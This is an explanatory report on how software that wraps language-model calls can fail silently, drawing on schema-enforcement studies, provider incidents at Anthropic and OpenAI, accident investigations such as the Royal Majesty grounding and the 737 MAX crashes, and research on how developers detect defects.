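Models sometimes ignore a schema in the prompt, but the provider can also enforce it. Singh and colleagues tested enforcement with three models on the meeting transcripts. It made little difference to the values in either direction. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share of replies that fit the schema rose from 86.0% to 95.6%, and exact values rose from 23.7% to 27.0%. For GPT-5.4, both figures fell, to 80.8% and 17.3%.

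With larger schemas, a provider's structured output mode can reduce the number of valid replies. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models to extract data from 35 PDF documents, including loan agreements, CVs and company filings. When the schema appeared only in the prompt, 107 of the 210 replies were valid (51%). With each provider's structured output mode, only 77 were valid (37%).

A method meant to guarantee the format can still fail to produce valid replies, because providers enforce only some features of the schema language and reject schemas that are too large or complex. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs, so the number of valid replies on that task fell from 26 out of 42 to none. The schema for company filings had 369 fields, and no model produced a valid reply in either mode.

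The results were more mixed than the total suggests. For research papers, GPT-5.2 correctly filled 6.2% of the fields when the schema was in the prompt and 51.0% in structured mode. GPT-5 rose from zero to 32.3% on the same papers, but fell from 86.9% to 70.0% on loan agreements. Ferguson and colleagues suggest that following a grammar over thousands of tokens may draw the model's attention away from the document, but they didn't test this.

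If a provider rejects a schema, the developer finds out on the first call, as long as the wrapper passes the error on. Schema enforcement is harder to judge when it works, because it may replace visibly broken replies with replies that only look right.

A study of restaurant orders makes it possible to estimate how often that happens. For *When JSON Is Not Enough*, Li (2026) wrote 300 orders for a menu of seven items and had four openly available models turn each one into data that a till could process. Each model did this twice, once with the schema only in the prompt and once with the provider enforcing it. A model could accept an order, ask for clarification or reject it as unsafe. A result counted as correct only if it matched the expected order exactly, including sizes, extras and allergies.

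With enforcement, every reply from every model fitted the schema. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, always fitted the schema even without enforcement. It got 83.0% of orders right from the prompt alone and 81.3% with enforcement, a difference small enough to be chance.

Qwen3-30B also produced perfectly valid data in both modes but got fewer than a third of the orders right. One customer wrote "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries", and the model accepted the order. Another wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, and the model put avocado in both. It also accepted a burger with pineapple, though the menu didn't offer pineapple as an extra.

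The figures for a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, show what enforcement did to failures:

| Llama-3.1-8B, 300 orders | Schema in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks the schema | 94 | 0 |
| Fits the schema but is wrong | 111 | 192 |
| Correct | 95 | 108 |

The middle row can be calculated from Li's percentages if an order had to fit the schema to count as correct. Enforcing the schema removed 94 failures that any parser would have caught. It added only 13 correct orders, an increase that could be due to chance, and 81 wrong orders that a parser would accept.

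Enforcement did improve safety. Without it, Llama wrongly accepted 40 of the 300 orders, for example when a dish contained the customer's allergen. With it, that number fell to 25. A restaurant would presumably still prefer the old parsing errors to most of those 192 orders, since a program can retry a broken reply or pass it to staff.

Li's orders are artificial, and the weakest models in the study are far behind current ones. GPT-OSS 120B accepted no unsafe orders with enforcement. As models improve, wrong values become rarer, but the schema doesn't get better at finding the ones that remain.

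### When the provider changes something

The provider can also change the model, the servers or the route between them. The function will still accept a ticket and return one of five words, but the accuracy a developer measured in July may not hold in August, even if nobody has edited the program.

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers, which Anthropic eventually traced to three separate bugs. The table draws on Anthropic's public record of the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), and on two accounts of the company's later post-mortem: InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) and The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*.

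| Bug | Effect | Main models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| A routing error sent requests to the wrong servers | Worse answers | Sonnet 4, 5 August to 4 September |
| A misconfiguration disrupted how some servers generated tokens | Odd characters or broken code | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler fault affected the step that picks out the likeliest tokens | Poor choices of token | Haiku 3.5, for almost two weeks |

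The routing error became more frequent on 29 August and affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic's API was among the affected services, so the bugs could reach any wrapper that used these models. A program would have requested the same model as before and received a reply in the usual form.

Anthropic opened a public incident in early September, about four weeks after the first bug appeared. On 9 September it reported that it had fixed two bugs and was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It closed the incident on 17 September. The company said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

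According to the post-mortem that Willison (2025) quotes in *Anthropic*, the company's evaluations long missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, which made the bad replies harder to examine. The bugs overlapped, and each caused different symptoms at different rates across the three types of chip on which Anthropic runs Claude. InfoQ quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised an apparent lack of automated tests for individual components.

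A developer outside the company would have had even less chance of noticing. Suppose that `classify` normally gets a share *p* of its tickets wrong, and that a bug affects a share *q* of calls and raises their error rate by *d*. The overall error rate rises by *q* × *d*. For that rise to be twice as large as the usual random variation (the standard error), the developer has to check about this many tickets by hand:

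*n* ≈ 4*p*(1 − *p*) / (*qd*)²

If the normal error rate is 5% and a bug raises it by 10 percentage points for 16% of calls, a developer would need about 740 tickets to detect the bug, all from the worst hour. For most of August, the routing error affected only a small percentage of requests. If it affected 1%, the developer would need about 190,000 tickets.

Bugs that don't cause a crash are common in the software that runs language models. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, examined 929 bugs in five widely used open-source programs of this kind. More than 35% had symptoms other than a crash, including slow performance, incorrect output and internal faults that the software didn't detect. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for garbled characters, incoherent text, inconsistent answers, unusual lengths and repeated phrases. Most of these signs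 appear in running text, so if a function returns only one of five words, the only sign a developer could see is inconsistency between calls.

Anthropic had a second episode in the spring of 2026. This time the models and the API were fine, but the software Anthropic had built on top of them had faults. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a library that other developers use to build agents.

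The first change, on 4 March, lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers. Anthropic wanted to shorten long waits, and it told users about the change through a notice in the product. Most users kept the new default, but many complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic released an update that was supposed to delete old reasoning from a session once, after an hour without activity, but a bug made it keep deleting reasoning at every turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The faulty code had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers took more than a week to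 find the cause, which they fixed on 10 April.

In the last change, on 16 April, Anthropic added two sentences to the system prompt instructing the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words and its final answers to 100 unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. Complaints then led Anthropic to run a broader set of tests. One showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the sentences on 20 April.

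*Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) covered the complaints in Fortune on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. The company had been investigating since early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic credits users who sent in specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

Wrappers contain everything that went wrong here: a default setting, code that decides what goes into the prompt, and instructions that the developer didn't write. Developers who used the Agent SDK during those weeks could have had these problems without changing a line of code, while those who called the API directly had none of them. Anthropic's tests of the model itself would not have detected them.

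Provider notices can help, but they may not show whether a model's answers have become worse. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident called *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), which covered three parts of its API. In its first notice, the company said only that it was investigating a potential issue. "Degraded performance" might mean slow replies, failed requests or worse answers. A developer's own charts would show the first two, but someone deciding whether to trust that morning's 10,000 classifications would need to know whether the answers were worse.

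### Which model answered?

Recording the model's name with each call may not identify a fixed version. Of the nine models that Verma called through OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, three had a dated version in either the request or the reply. For the other six, the API returned the same general name that Verma had sent. If the provider had replaced the model behind that name during the study, the records would have looked the same. Some wrappers, such as the BigQuery function that chooses a model for the analyst, provide even less information.

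To test whether an API serves the advertised model, an outside auditor can send the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same settings, and check whether the answers follow the same distribution. Suppose the trusted copy answers "billing" to the kettle ticket 70% of the time and the API does so 55% of the time. With 100 calls to each, the difference is about 2.2 times its standard error and could still be due to chance. With 1,000 calls to each, it is about seven times its standard error, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

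Such a result wouldn't prove that the provider had substituted a cheaper model, because a hidden instruction, an ignored temperature setting or a serving bug would also shift the answers. A substitute could also pass if it answered the chosen prompts the same way, so an audit needs prompts that similar models answer differently.

The method works best for models whose weights anyone can download, because an auditor can run the trusted copy independently. For closed models such as Claude and GPT, only the company has a copy. An outsider can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may show that something changed, but not whether the cause was a new model, a different prompt or a server fault.

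## What have accidents in aviation, shipping and nuclear power shown about automation that hides its state?

Long before developers wrapped language models in functions, pilots, ships' officers and power-plant operators were supervising machines they couldn't fully see, and they had accidents in which they misunderstood what the equipment was doing. Investigators have reconstructed some of these accidents almost minute by minute, which developers can rarely do for a silent failure.

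### Why people are poor at watching automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants, is the starting point for much of the research. It argued that engineers who automate a job leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate. The operator still has to check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't, and automation makes people worse at both.

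Someone who runs a process by hand keeps a current picture of its state in mind. Bainbridge mentions operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture. Operators who have only been monitoring lack it and are out of practice, so they notice faults late and handle them badly. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Slides by the company SA Technologies attribute the loss of that picture to lapses in monitoring, changes in feedback and the passive nature of watching.

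Bainbridge, citing laboratory research from 1950, wrote that when a display hardly ever changes, even someone who is keen to do well can watch it effectively for only about 30 minutes. An alarm can monitor it instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers often make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

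Automation can also hide a fault by correcting for it. Suppose a tank is leaking and a controller keeps opening the inlet further to hold the level steady. The gauge reads normal until the inlet is fully open, and by then the leak is large. Automatic retries hide a failing model host in much the same way. Bainbridge advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

Bainbridge argued that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than a person, the person can't check those decisions one by one as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Ticket sorting is easier in this respect because anyone at the support desk could check a single answer, though they couldn't check forty thousand.

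### Mode errors and automation surprises

Many machines have modes, which are settings that change what a control does. A mode error happens when someone does what would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. Early research on these errors dealt with devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something. *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) points out that cockpit automation can also change mode without a new command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude.

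Sarter and Woods give the example of an airliner that crashed short of the runway at Bangalore. In its "open descent" mode, the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by descending. Pilots could select this mode directly, but it also came on if they chose a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Sarter and Woods conclude that the pilot must not have known the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

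Wrapped functions can have hidden modes too, as when BigQuery's AI.IF switches from Gemini to a simpler model.

The broader term is automation surprise, when automation does something its operator did not expect, usually because its state was not visible. Woods and Sarter (1998) describe how this happens in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drawing on an earlier handbook chapter, *Automation surprises* (Sarter, Woods and Billings, 1997). The crew expects the automation to do one thing but it will do another, perhaps because of a wrong input or an automatic mode change. The crew finds out later, usually from the aircraft's movements instead of its displays. The risk is greatest when the automation acts without an immediate instruction, the crew does not fully understand how it works, and the displays give weak feedback.

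Model checking can find some automation surprises before they happen. Rushby's *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* describes the machine and the operator's understanding of it each as a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program then searches for any sequence of events after which the two descriptions no longer match. The developer of `classify` might assume that it returns "other" only when the model chooses "other". If the wrapper also returns "other" after a timeout, the search would find that case. It couldn't find a ticket that the model puts in the wrong category, because no rule in the wrapper determines which category the model chooses.

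### Twenty pilots in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested how well 20 pilots understood their cockpit automation during a flight of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. Fourteen had experience with this kind of automated cockpit, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor played the co-pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced faults and recorded what the pilots did. Both also asked questions during quiet periods, so that the pilots had to use their knowledge in context.

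Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. They did much worse when the situation was unusual or when they had to predict what the automation would do next:

| What the pilots had to do or know | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Name the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 expected both |
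| Know the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 |
| Turn off the automatic approach mode once it has locked on | 3 of 20 knew all three ways, 7 knew none |

The autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the levers forward again if a pilot pulls them back below 64 knots without disconnecting it. When asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three of the sixteen realised they had missed this step. One of the four who answered correctly thought disconnecting it was standard procedure and didn't know the reason for it.

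Later in the flight, the simulator lost the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The matching indicator and guidance bars disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that making something disappear may be a poor way to signal a fault. The fault in the earlier BigQuery example also showed up as something missing, when 800 reviews dropped out of both queries. Unlike the pilots, the analyst wasn't looking where the reviews should have been.

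Many pilots didn't know where the gaps in their knowledge were. "I never knew that I did not know this", one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots can go for years without discovering these gaps, because they stick to a few familiar methods and seldom face unusual situations.

The pilots were volunteers, and they described the abandoned take-off instead of carrying it out. Sarter and Woods didn't time how long pilots took to notice the lost signal or compare them with a second group that had better displays. The study is good evidence that experienced people can misunderstand automation they use every day, but it can't show how much a different display would have helped.

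### A fallback that looked normal: the Royal Majesty

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. The following evening, in clear weather, it ran aground near Nantucket Island, 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

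The ship's autopilot took its position from a GPS receiver. At 12:52, less than an hour after departure, the receiver lost its satellite signal because the antenna cable had come loose. The signal returned briefly and disappeared for good at about 13:12.

The cruise line had configured the receiver to fall back on dead reckoning, which calculates the ship's current position from its last known position, heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't correct for wind and current, which were pushing the ship steadily west. The receiver kept sending latitudes and longitudes in the same format and under the same identifier.

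The receiver did report the change, in four ways, but none of these reports alerted an officer:

| Signal from the receiver | Why it didn't help |
|---|---|
| A series of chirps lasting one second | The receiver was in the chart room, behind the main console |
| The letters "SOL" and "DR" on its small screen | Officers copied the coordinates from this screen without noticing the letters |
| A status marker in the data that changed from valid to invalid | The autopilot's software didn't check it |
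| A switch that could trigger an external alarm | Nobody had connected an alarm |

The status marker failed because two companies had made different assumptions. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that any device using the receiver's data would check the marker. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without a satellite position to send empty fields or stop sending. The industry's data standard gave a receiver like this one no way to indicate that it was using dead reckoning. The NTSB still concluded that STN Atlas should have programmed the autopilot to read the marker.

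The autopilot also had an alarm for bad positions. It calculated its own position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed sensor. They agreed almost perfectly, so the alarm did not sound.

The crew's manual check had the same weakness. Officers marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always matched the screen.

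The ship also had a Loran-C receiver, which worked out its position from radio stations on land. Over about 33 and a half hours, the ship drifted 17 nautical miles off course. Officers expected the two receivers to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. At the average rate of drift, the error would have passed that limit after about two hours, and a proper comparison could have exposed it at any time in the remaining 31 hours. The chief officer testified to comparing the receivers twice on the last evening and finding them about a mile apart. The NTSB concluded that no one had been deliberately cross-checking them.

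The crew had other clues that evening. The chief officer saw a buoy on radar at the expected time and place for the entrance to the shipping lane, but it was probably a different buoy, and the officer didn't confirm it by eye. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain it had been sighted, because the GPS showed the ship on course. Lookouts reported unexpected red lights and then blue and white water ahead, but the second officer did nothing. The shallow-water alarm was set to 0 metres, the setting for harbours, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

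When the GPS signal had been poor before, the map had usually jumped around and the loud alarm had gone off, so the officers had learned to assume that no alarm meant no fault. With a steady map and no alarm, they had little reason to look for two small sets of letters in another room. According to the NTSB, they were in effect "sailing the map display".

The NTSB blamed both the officers' overreliance on the automation and the design of the equipment. Researchers disagree about which to emphasise. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes measuring an individual's thinking against a norm from studying how people and machines make sense of a situation together. Woods and Sarter clearly favour the second approach, and they list replies they have heard from designers, such as that the system "performed as designed", which was largely true of each component on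 the *Royal Majesty*.

The NTSB recommended that the data standard explicitly mark dead-reckoned positions and that important alarms continue until someone turns them off. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter to STN Atlas, described the accident as a single-point "silent" failure, meaning that one fault was enough to cause it and nothing signaled that fault. The NTSB asked the company to build systems that compare several independent receivers and alert the crew when a receiver changes mode. It also asked for an analysis of how each finished installation could fail, because the details often differ from ship to ship.

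Wrapped model calls have the same problem when they fall back silently, returning a substitute model's answer or a default value in the same form as a normal answer. A gateway may record the substitution in a field of its response, as the GPS receiver did with its status marker. But if the typed function returns only "billing", that field has no more effect than the marker did. Dead reckoning would have been an adequate fallback for a short interruption if the officers had known they were relying on it.

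### A light for the command: Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open. According to the commission that President Carter appointed to investigate, pumps that helped to cool the reactor stopped at about four in the morning. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it, as intended. The reactor shut down within seconds. Once the pressure had fallen, the control system sent the valve a signal to close, but it stayed open.

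A light on the control panel went out. The operators took this to mean that the valve had closed, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Cooling water escaped for two hours and 22 minutes, until someone closed a backup valve in the same line.

Other instruments held clues. The pipe beyond the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking before the accident, so the heat didn't seem remarkable. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on a panel behind the main controls. Another gauge suggested that the cooling system held too much water, and the operators cut back the emergency supply. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Bainbridge later warned more generally that a mass of flashing red lights confuses operators instead of helping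 them.

The commission criticised the control room's design as well as the operators' training and procedures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later required control rooms to show directly whether a relief valve is open or closed.

A status code of 200 resembles that light when a developer treats it as evidence that the answer is right. So does a log entry that reads "ticket routed" if the program writes it after sending a request to the billing queue but before the queue has accepted it. Both records are accurate, but people mistakenly treat them as evidence of something they don't measure.

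The remedy is harder to apply to language model calls. Engineers could put a sensor on the valve, and a program can similarly wait for the queue to confirm that it has the ticket. But no sensor can detect whether "delivery" is the right category, so developers have to rely on outside comparisons and indirect signs. An unusual number of tickets in one category is one such sign, as the hot pipe was for the valve.

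### A function the pilots didn't know about: the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX had a function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It was meant to act when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual and training.

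On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall that wasn't happening, and the displays showed that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, an automated function called MCAS began to push the nose down. The captain raised it again more than 20 times, and each time MCAS could start again a few seconds later. No message or light indicated that MCAS was operating. The aircraft crashed after about 12 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

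A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the evening before. They switched off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer, adjusted it by hand and landed safely. They didn't need to know about MCAS to do this. But their written report mentioned only some of the symptoms and left out the action that had saved the flight, so the next crew didn't learn of it.

Pilots had been flying the MAX for nearly 18 months when Boeing first described MCAS to airlines, in November 2018. The second accident, on 10 March 2019, happened after the function had become public knowledge. A false sensor reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. The crew switched off the stabilizer's electric motor but couldn't move the stabilizer by hand at high speed. After the power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. The flight lasted about six minutes, and all 157 people on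 board died. Telling pilots about a function doesn't ensure that they can recognise it amid alarms or overcome it in time.

Indonesian investigators of the first crash listed the missing guidance on MCAS as a contributing factor. In 2019, American investigators recommended that manufacturers consider how pilots respond to several alerts at once, instead of assuming they will respond immediately and correctly. Before the MAX returned to service, US regulators required software that compares both sensors, activates MCAS only once per event and lets pilots overcome it with the control column. They also required new training.

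A wrapper has an undisclosed function when it changes a prompt, setting or answer without the developer's knowledge. A developer who doesn't know that a gateway is compressing long tickets will probably respond to wrong answers by rewording the instructions or trying a stronger model, because those are the parts they can see, but neither change will restore the missing text.

OpenRouter's compression feature is a milder case than MCAS because OpenRouter documents it, whereas the MAX manual did not describe MCAS. Still, an analyst who inherits a query may not know which product's documentation to read. There is also a parallel with the flight the evening before the Lion Air crash, since a developer who can bypass the wrapper and send the ticket straight to the model may be able to locate the fault without knowing what caused it.

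### How developers differ from pilots and officers

Developers rarely have to act within seconds, which gives them a great advantage over crews. The captain of flight 610 couldn't stop the aircraft to read a manual. If the kettle ticket goes to the wrong queue, a developer can rerun the function on it, try different instructions and move the ticket the next day. Developers can also test a wrapper before they use it, by cutting off the connection or sending an empty ticket. Many can also add instruments. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* couldn't reprogram the autopilot to read the status marker, but a developer can often get the equivalent information by changing one setting.

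These advantages depend on someone having saved the prompt as sent, since otherwise a developer can replay the ticket but not the call.

Developers have far more to check than the ship's officers, who plotted one position about once an hour. Reading 10,000 model answers at ten seconds each would take nearly 28 hours. The half-hour limit on attention matters less here than it did on a ship's bridge, because in many programs nobody is watching. That limit also comes from research on rare events, which wrong answers may not be. If 5% of a function's answers are wrong, a person who carefully reads a hundred will probably find several.

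Pilots tend to discover an automation surprise when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. Developers get no such signal when a model returns a wrong category. A crew is also aboard the vehicle it supervises, whereas a wrong category mostly affects customers and support staff rather than the developers.

Aircraft and reactors need formal approval, so someone has to examine their designs, although this process missed both the misleading light and the danger of MCAS. An analyst can add a language model to a company's weekly report with one line of SQL, without such a review. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of Bainbridge's ideas, found a related problem in cloud computing, where systems can become less dependable because cheap resources let developers bypass company procedures.

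Accident reports can't show how often hidden states cause harm. Investigators study flights and voyages that ended badly, and in hindsight the important clue stands out from the others. Woods and Sarter note that in everyday flying, breakdowns between crew and automation happen occasionally and usually have no significant consequences. Most fallbacks in wrappers presumably have no significant consequences either.

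### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about how information travels apply best to software, because they don't depend on how tired, skilled or trusting people are. Even an attentive developer can't spot a fallback that looks the same as a normal answer. Software loses a warning when the next program doesn't read the field containing it, just as happened on the ship. The server failures that Yuan and colleagues studied also suggest that these lessons apply to software.

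The lesson of the *Royal Majesty*'s useless alarm applies just as directly to wrappers: a check is of little use if it shares its inputs with the thing it checks. Suppose a wrapper asks two models to classify each ticket and reports a problem only if they disagree. Each model is wrong on 5% of tickets. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, of tickets. But if four of those five percentage points come from tickets that the gateway has cut short, and both models make the same mistake on the same shortened text, they will agree on a wrong answer for at least 4% of tickets, about 16 times as many. A developer could detect the shortening at once by comparing the text sent to the models with the customer's original message, whereas comparing the models' answers would reveal little about it.

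The findings about attention and trust are only suggestive for software developers. A developer whose function has worked for months may plausibly stop checking it, as the officers stopped checking a receiver that had been reliable for years. But the pilots and officers had long training, fixed procedures and equipment with a limited number of modes, and none of these studies observed anyone writing software. Sarter and Woods's figure of 16 pilots out of 20 also cannot be used to estimate how many developers would miss a fallback.

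The advice about alarms needs the most adjustment for software. On a ship, a loud alarm that continues until someone silences it makes sense because losing the GPS signal is rare and matters every time. A function that handles forty thousand tickets a day and fails on 1% of them would set off that alarm 400 times a day. Its developers, like the operators at Three Mile Island, would soon have too many alarms to pick out the important ones.

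## How well do developers notice failures in software that calls models?

Unnoticed failures don't appear in bug trackers, so researchers can't count them directly. They have instead measured things that are easier to observe: how many defects an application contains, what information its developers lack, and how long a failure lasted before someone found it.

### Defects that nobody had reported

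Some of the oldest evidence concerns cloud services that label pictures, transcribe speech or classify the mood of a text. In *Are Machine Learning Cloud APIs Used Correctly?*, Wan, Liu and colleagues examined the August 2020 versions of 360 open-source applications that used such services from Google or Amazon. They found very few reports of misuse in bug trackers, so they checked every call in the code themselves and ran tests to confirm that each suspected mistake did some harm. About 69% of the applications had at least one such mistake.

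One of these applications suggests recipes from a photo of the inside of a fridge. Every call it made succeeded, but it missed most of the food because it used a function that describes the picture as a whole instead of one that labels each object. Wan and colleagues point out that developers in this position may easily blame the model when they only need to call a different function.

But the 69% covers much more than silent failures. The most common mistake, found in 206 applications, was passing on input without checking or converting it, which can cause exceptions that a developer would probably notice. Many other mistakes only made the software slower or more expensive. Those that made answers less accurate affected at most 39 applications, or 11%.

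In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with a vector database, which finds stored passages similar in meaning to a question. They found 546 defects of 18 types, and 77 of the applications had more than three types. Users had reported 320 of these defects. The researchers found the other 226 (41%) by searching every application for the same kinds of mistake. Apparently no users had reported those 226, although all the projects had active users.

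Ten of the 18 types can produce incorrect results. For example, a chatbot for PDF documents treated scanned pages as an empty file. Another application filed new documents by topic, so adding one could overwrite an earlier document on the same topic. In 85 applications, the prompt could grow beyond the model's limit, and the software then cut the text. That number is probably much lower now because current models accept far longer prompts, but the overwriting would happen with any model.

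Even when a failure produces a visible error, the application may make little use of it. DB-GPT, one application in the study, uses a model to turn plain-language requests into database queries. In a test with 1,534 requests, 24% of the queries contained syntax errors. The database reported such errors, but DB-GPT showed its users only the message "a client-side exception has occurred". According to Shao and colleagues, simple rules or a second attempt that included the error message would have fixed about a quarter of the errors.

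The libraries these applications are built on have bugs too. *The Foundation Cracks* (2025) examined bugs in language model libraries and traced between 32% and 48% of them to misuse of an API, which it links to the libraries' high level of abstraction and tangled dependencies. The libraries' existing tests couldn't detect most of the bugs. For 42% of the undetected bugs, no test used an input that would trigger the bug; for 32%, there was no test code for the faulty part; and for 26%, the tests couldn't tell a right result from a wrong one.

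### Six defects and 1,553 passing tests

Bilal and Mughal (2026), in *All Green, Still Broken*, describe how six defects reached users of an application they had built. The application collects rental listings. One language model screens them against a user's criteria, and another drafts a message about each suitable listing. The test suite grew to 1,553 tests in six weeks, and every test had to pass before a release.

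None of the six defects was a wrong answer from a model. In one, users in a newly added country couldn't save a search because a rule written for the first country rejected a valid entry. In another, the developers deliberately began collecting more listings, and a monitor set for the old volume showed a false "pipeline broken" page. One bug in a web form came back after a fix. It appeared only in a running browser, which the tests didn't use.

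Bilal and Mughal trace all six to the same cause. To get repeatable results, each test replaced something the developers didn't control, such as the browser or the user's country, with a fixed stand-in. Tests of wrapped functions often replace the model itself in the same way. A test for the support desk might use a line of code that always returns "billing" in place of the model, then check that the ticket reaches the billing queue. This test would pass even if the real model labelled every ticket "delivery".

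Bilal and Mughal also used a program to sort the project's 252 bug fixes by keywords in the developers' notes. It placed 110 of them (44%) at boundaries of this kind, but the share is approximate because the sorting relied on keywords. The count includes only bugs the two developers found, and they acknowledge that they may have missed others.

### What developers can't find out

Liang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prompts Are Programs Too!*, interviewed 20 developers who had written prompts for software, typically about ten each. Eleven weren't always confident that they understood how the model would behave, and one said, "I have never been confident". Some of their beliefs conflicted. Nine put worked examples in their prompts to get better results, while three thought examples made the model's output too repetitive or too close to the examples.

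Thirteen of the developers judged outputs by reading them, and six debugged by trying changes more or less at random. One of them missed being able to pause a program and inspect it step by step, as with ordinary code. Reading the code may not be enough either, because *LIDL* (2026) points out that defects in this kind of software often arise from the interaction between the code and the model. A participant in *Testing the Untestable?* (2025) also reported that bugs in a model's responses were sometimes hard for another person to re-create.

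The later study by Liang and colleagues lists 50 questions that developers ask when they change a prompt. The researchers built the list from unused parts of 16 of the earlier interviews, so the two studies aren't independent. They then watched eight graduate students work on their own projects, surveyed 50 developers (including those eight) and examined 72 tools. None of the tools answered 16 of the 50 questions. Four of the unanswered questions were among those that developers rated most frequent or most helpful to have answered:

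| Question that no tool answered | Arises often | Help would be very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Which other parts of the prompt relate to this part? | 92% | 80% |
| Which code does this part of the prompt depend on? | 91% | 83% |
| How representative are my test examples? | 90% | 90% |
| Which part of a change caused this behaviour? | 67% | 90% |

The survey asked respondents about a question only if they had rated the broader task as frequent or said help with it would be useful. Only 45% said they often had to work out what a prompt depends on, so the 91% for code dependencies doesn't describe developers in general.

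A wrapper makes the question about code the hardest to answer, because some of the code is in a package that someone else wrote. The developers in this study could at least open the code that built their prompts, but one student still spent more than 55 minutes of a session exploring it and trying to understand it.

Developers also don't always use the information available to them. Many tools record the prompt, the inputs and the model for each run, but only one of the eight students used an outside tool to see what a model had received. The same student tried several models in a game-playing agent, forgot which one an earlier run had used, and had to look it up on GitHub.

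### How long failures stay silent

The time to discovery is harder to measure, because someone has to reconstruct when the failure began. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, did this for a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses models from eight providers and sends its results as chat messages. Between April and early June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which no automated indicator showed the failure.

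| Why nobody noticed | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The computer in use behaved differently from the one used for development | 1 | A monitoring script crashed on unusual characters |
| The code relied on a false assumption | 4 | A model left out one line, and every later field moved up a place |
| Some layer swallowed the error or removed its cause | 5 | An exhausted quota appeared as "Bad Gateway" |
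| The system turned an error or stray text into a false account | 4 | Error messages became an industry analysis |
| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool failed | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had scheduled it |

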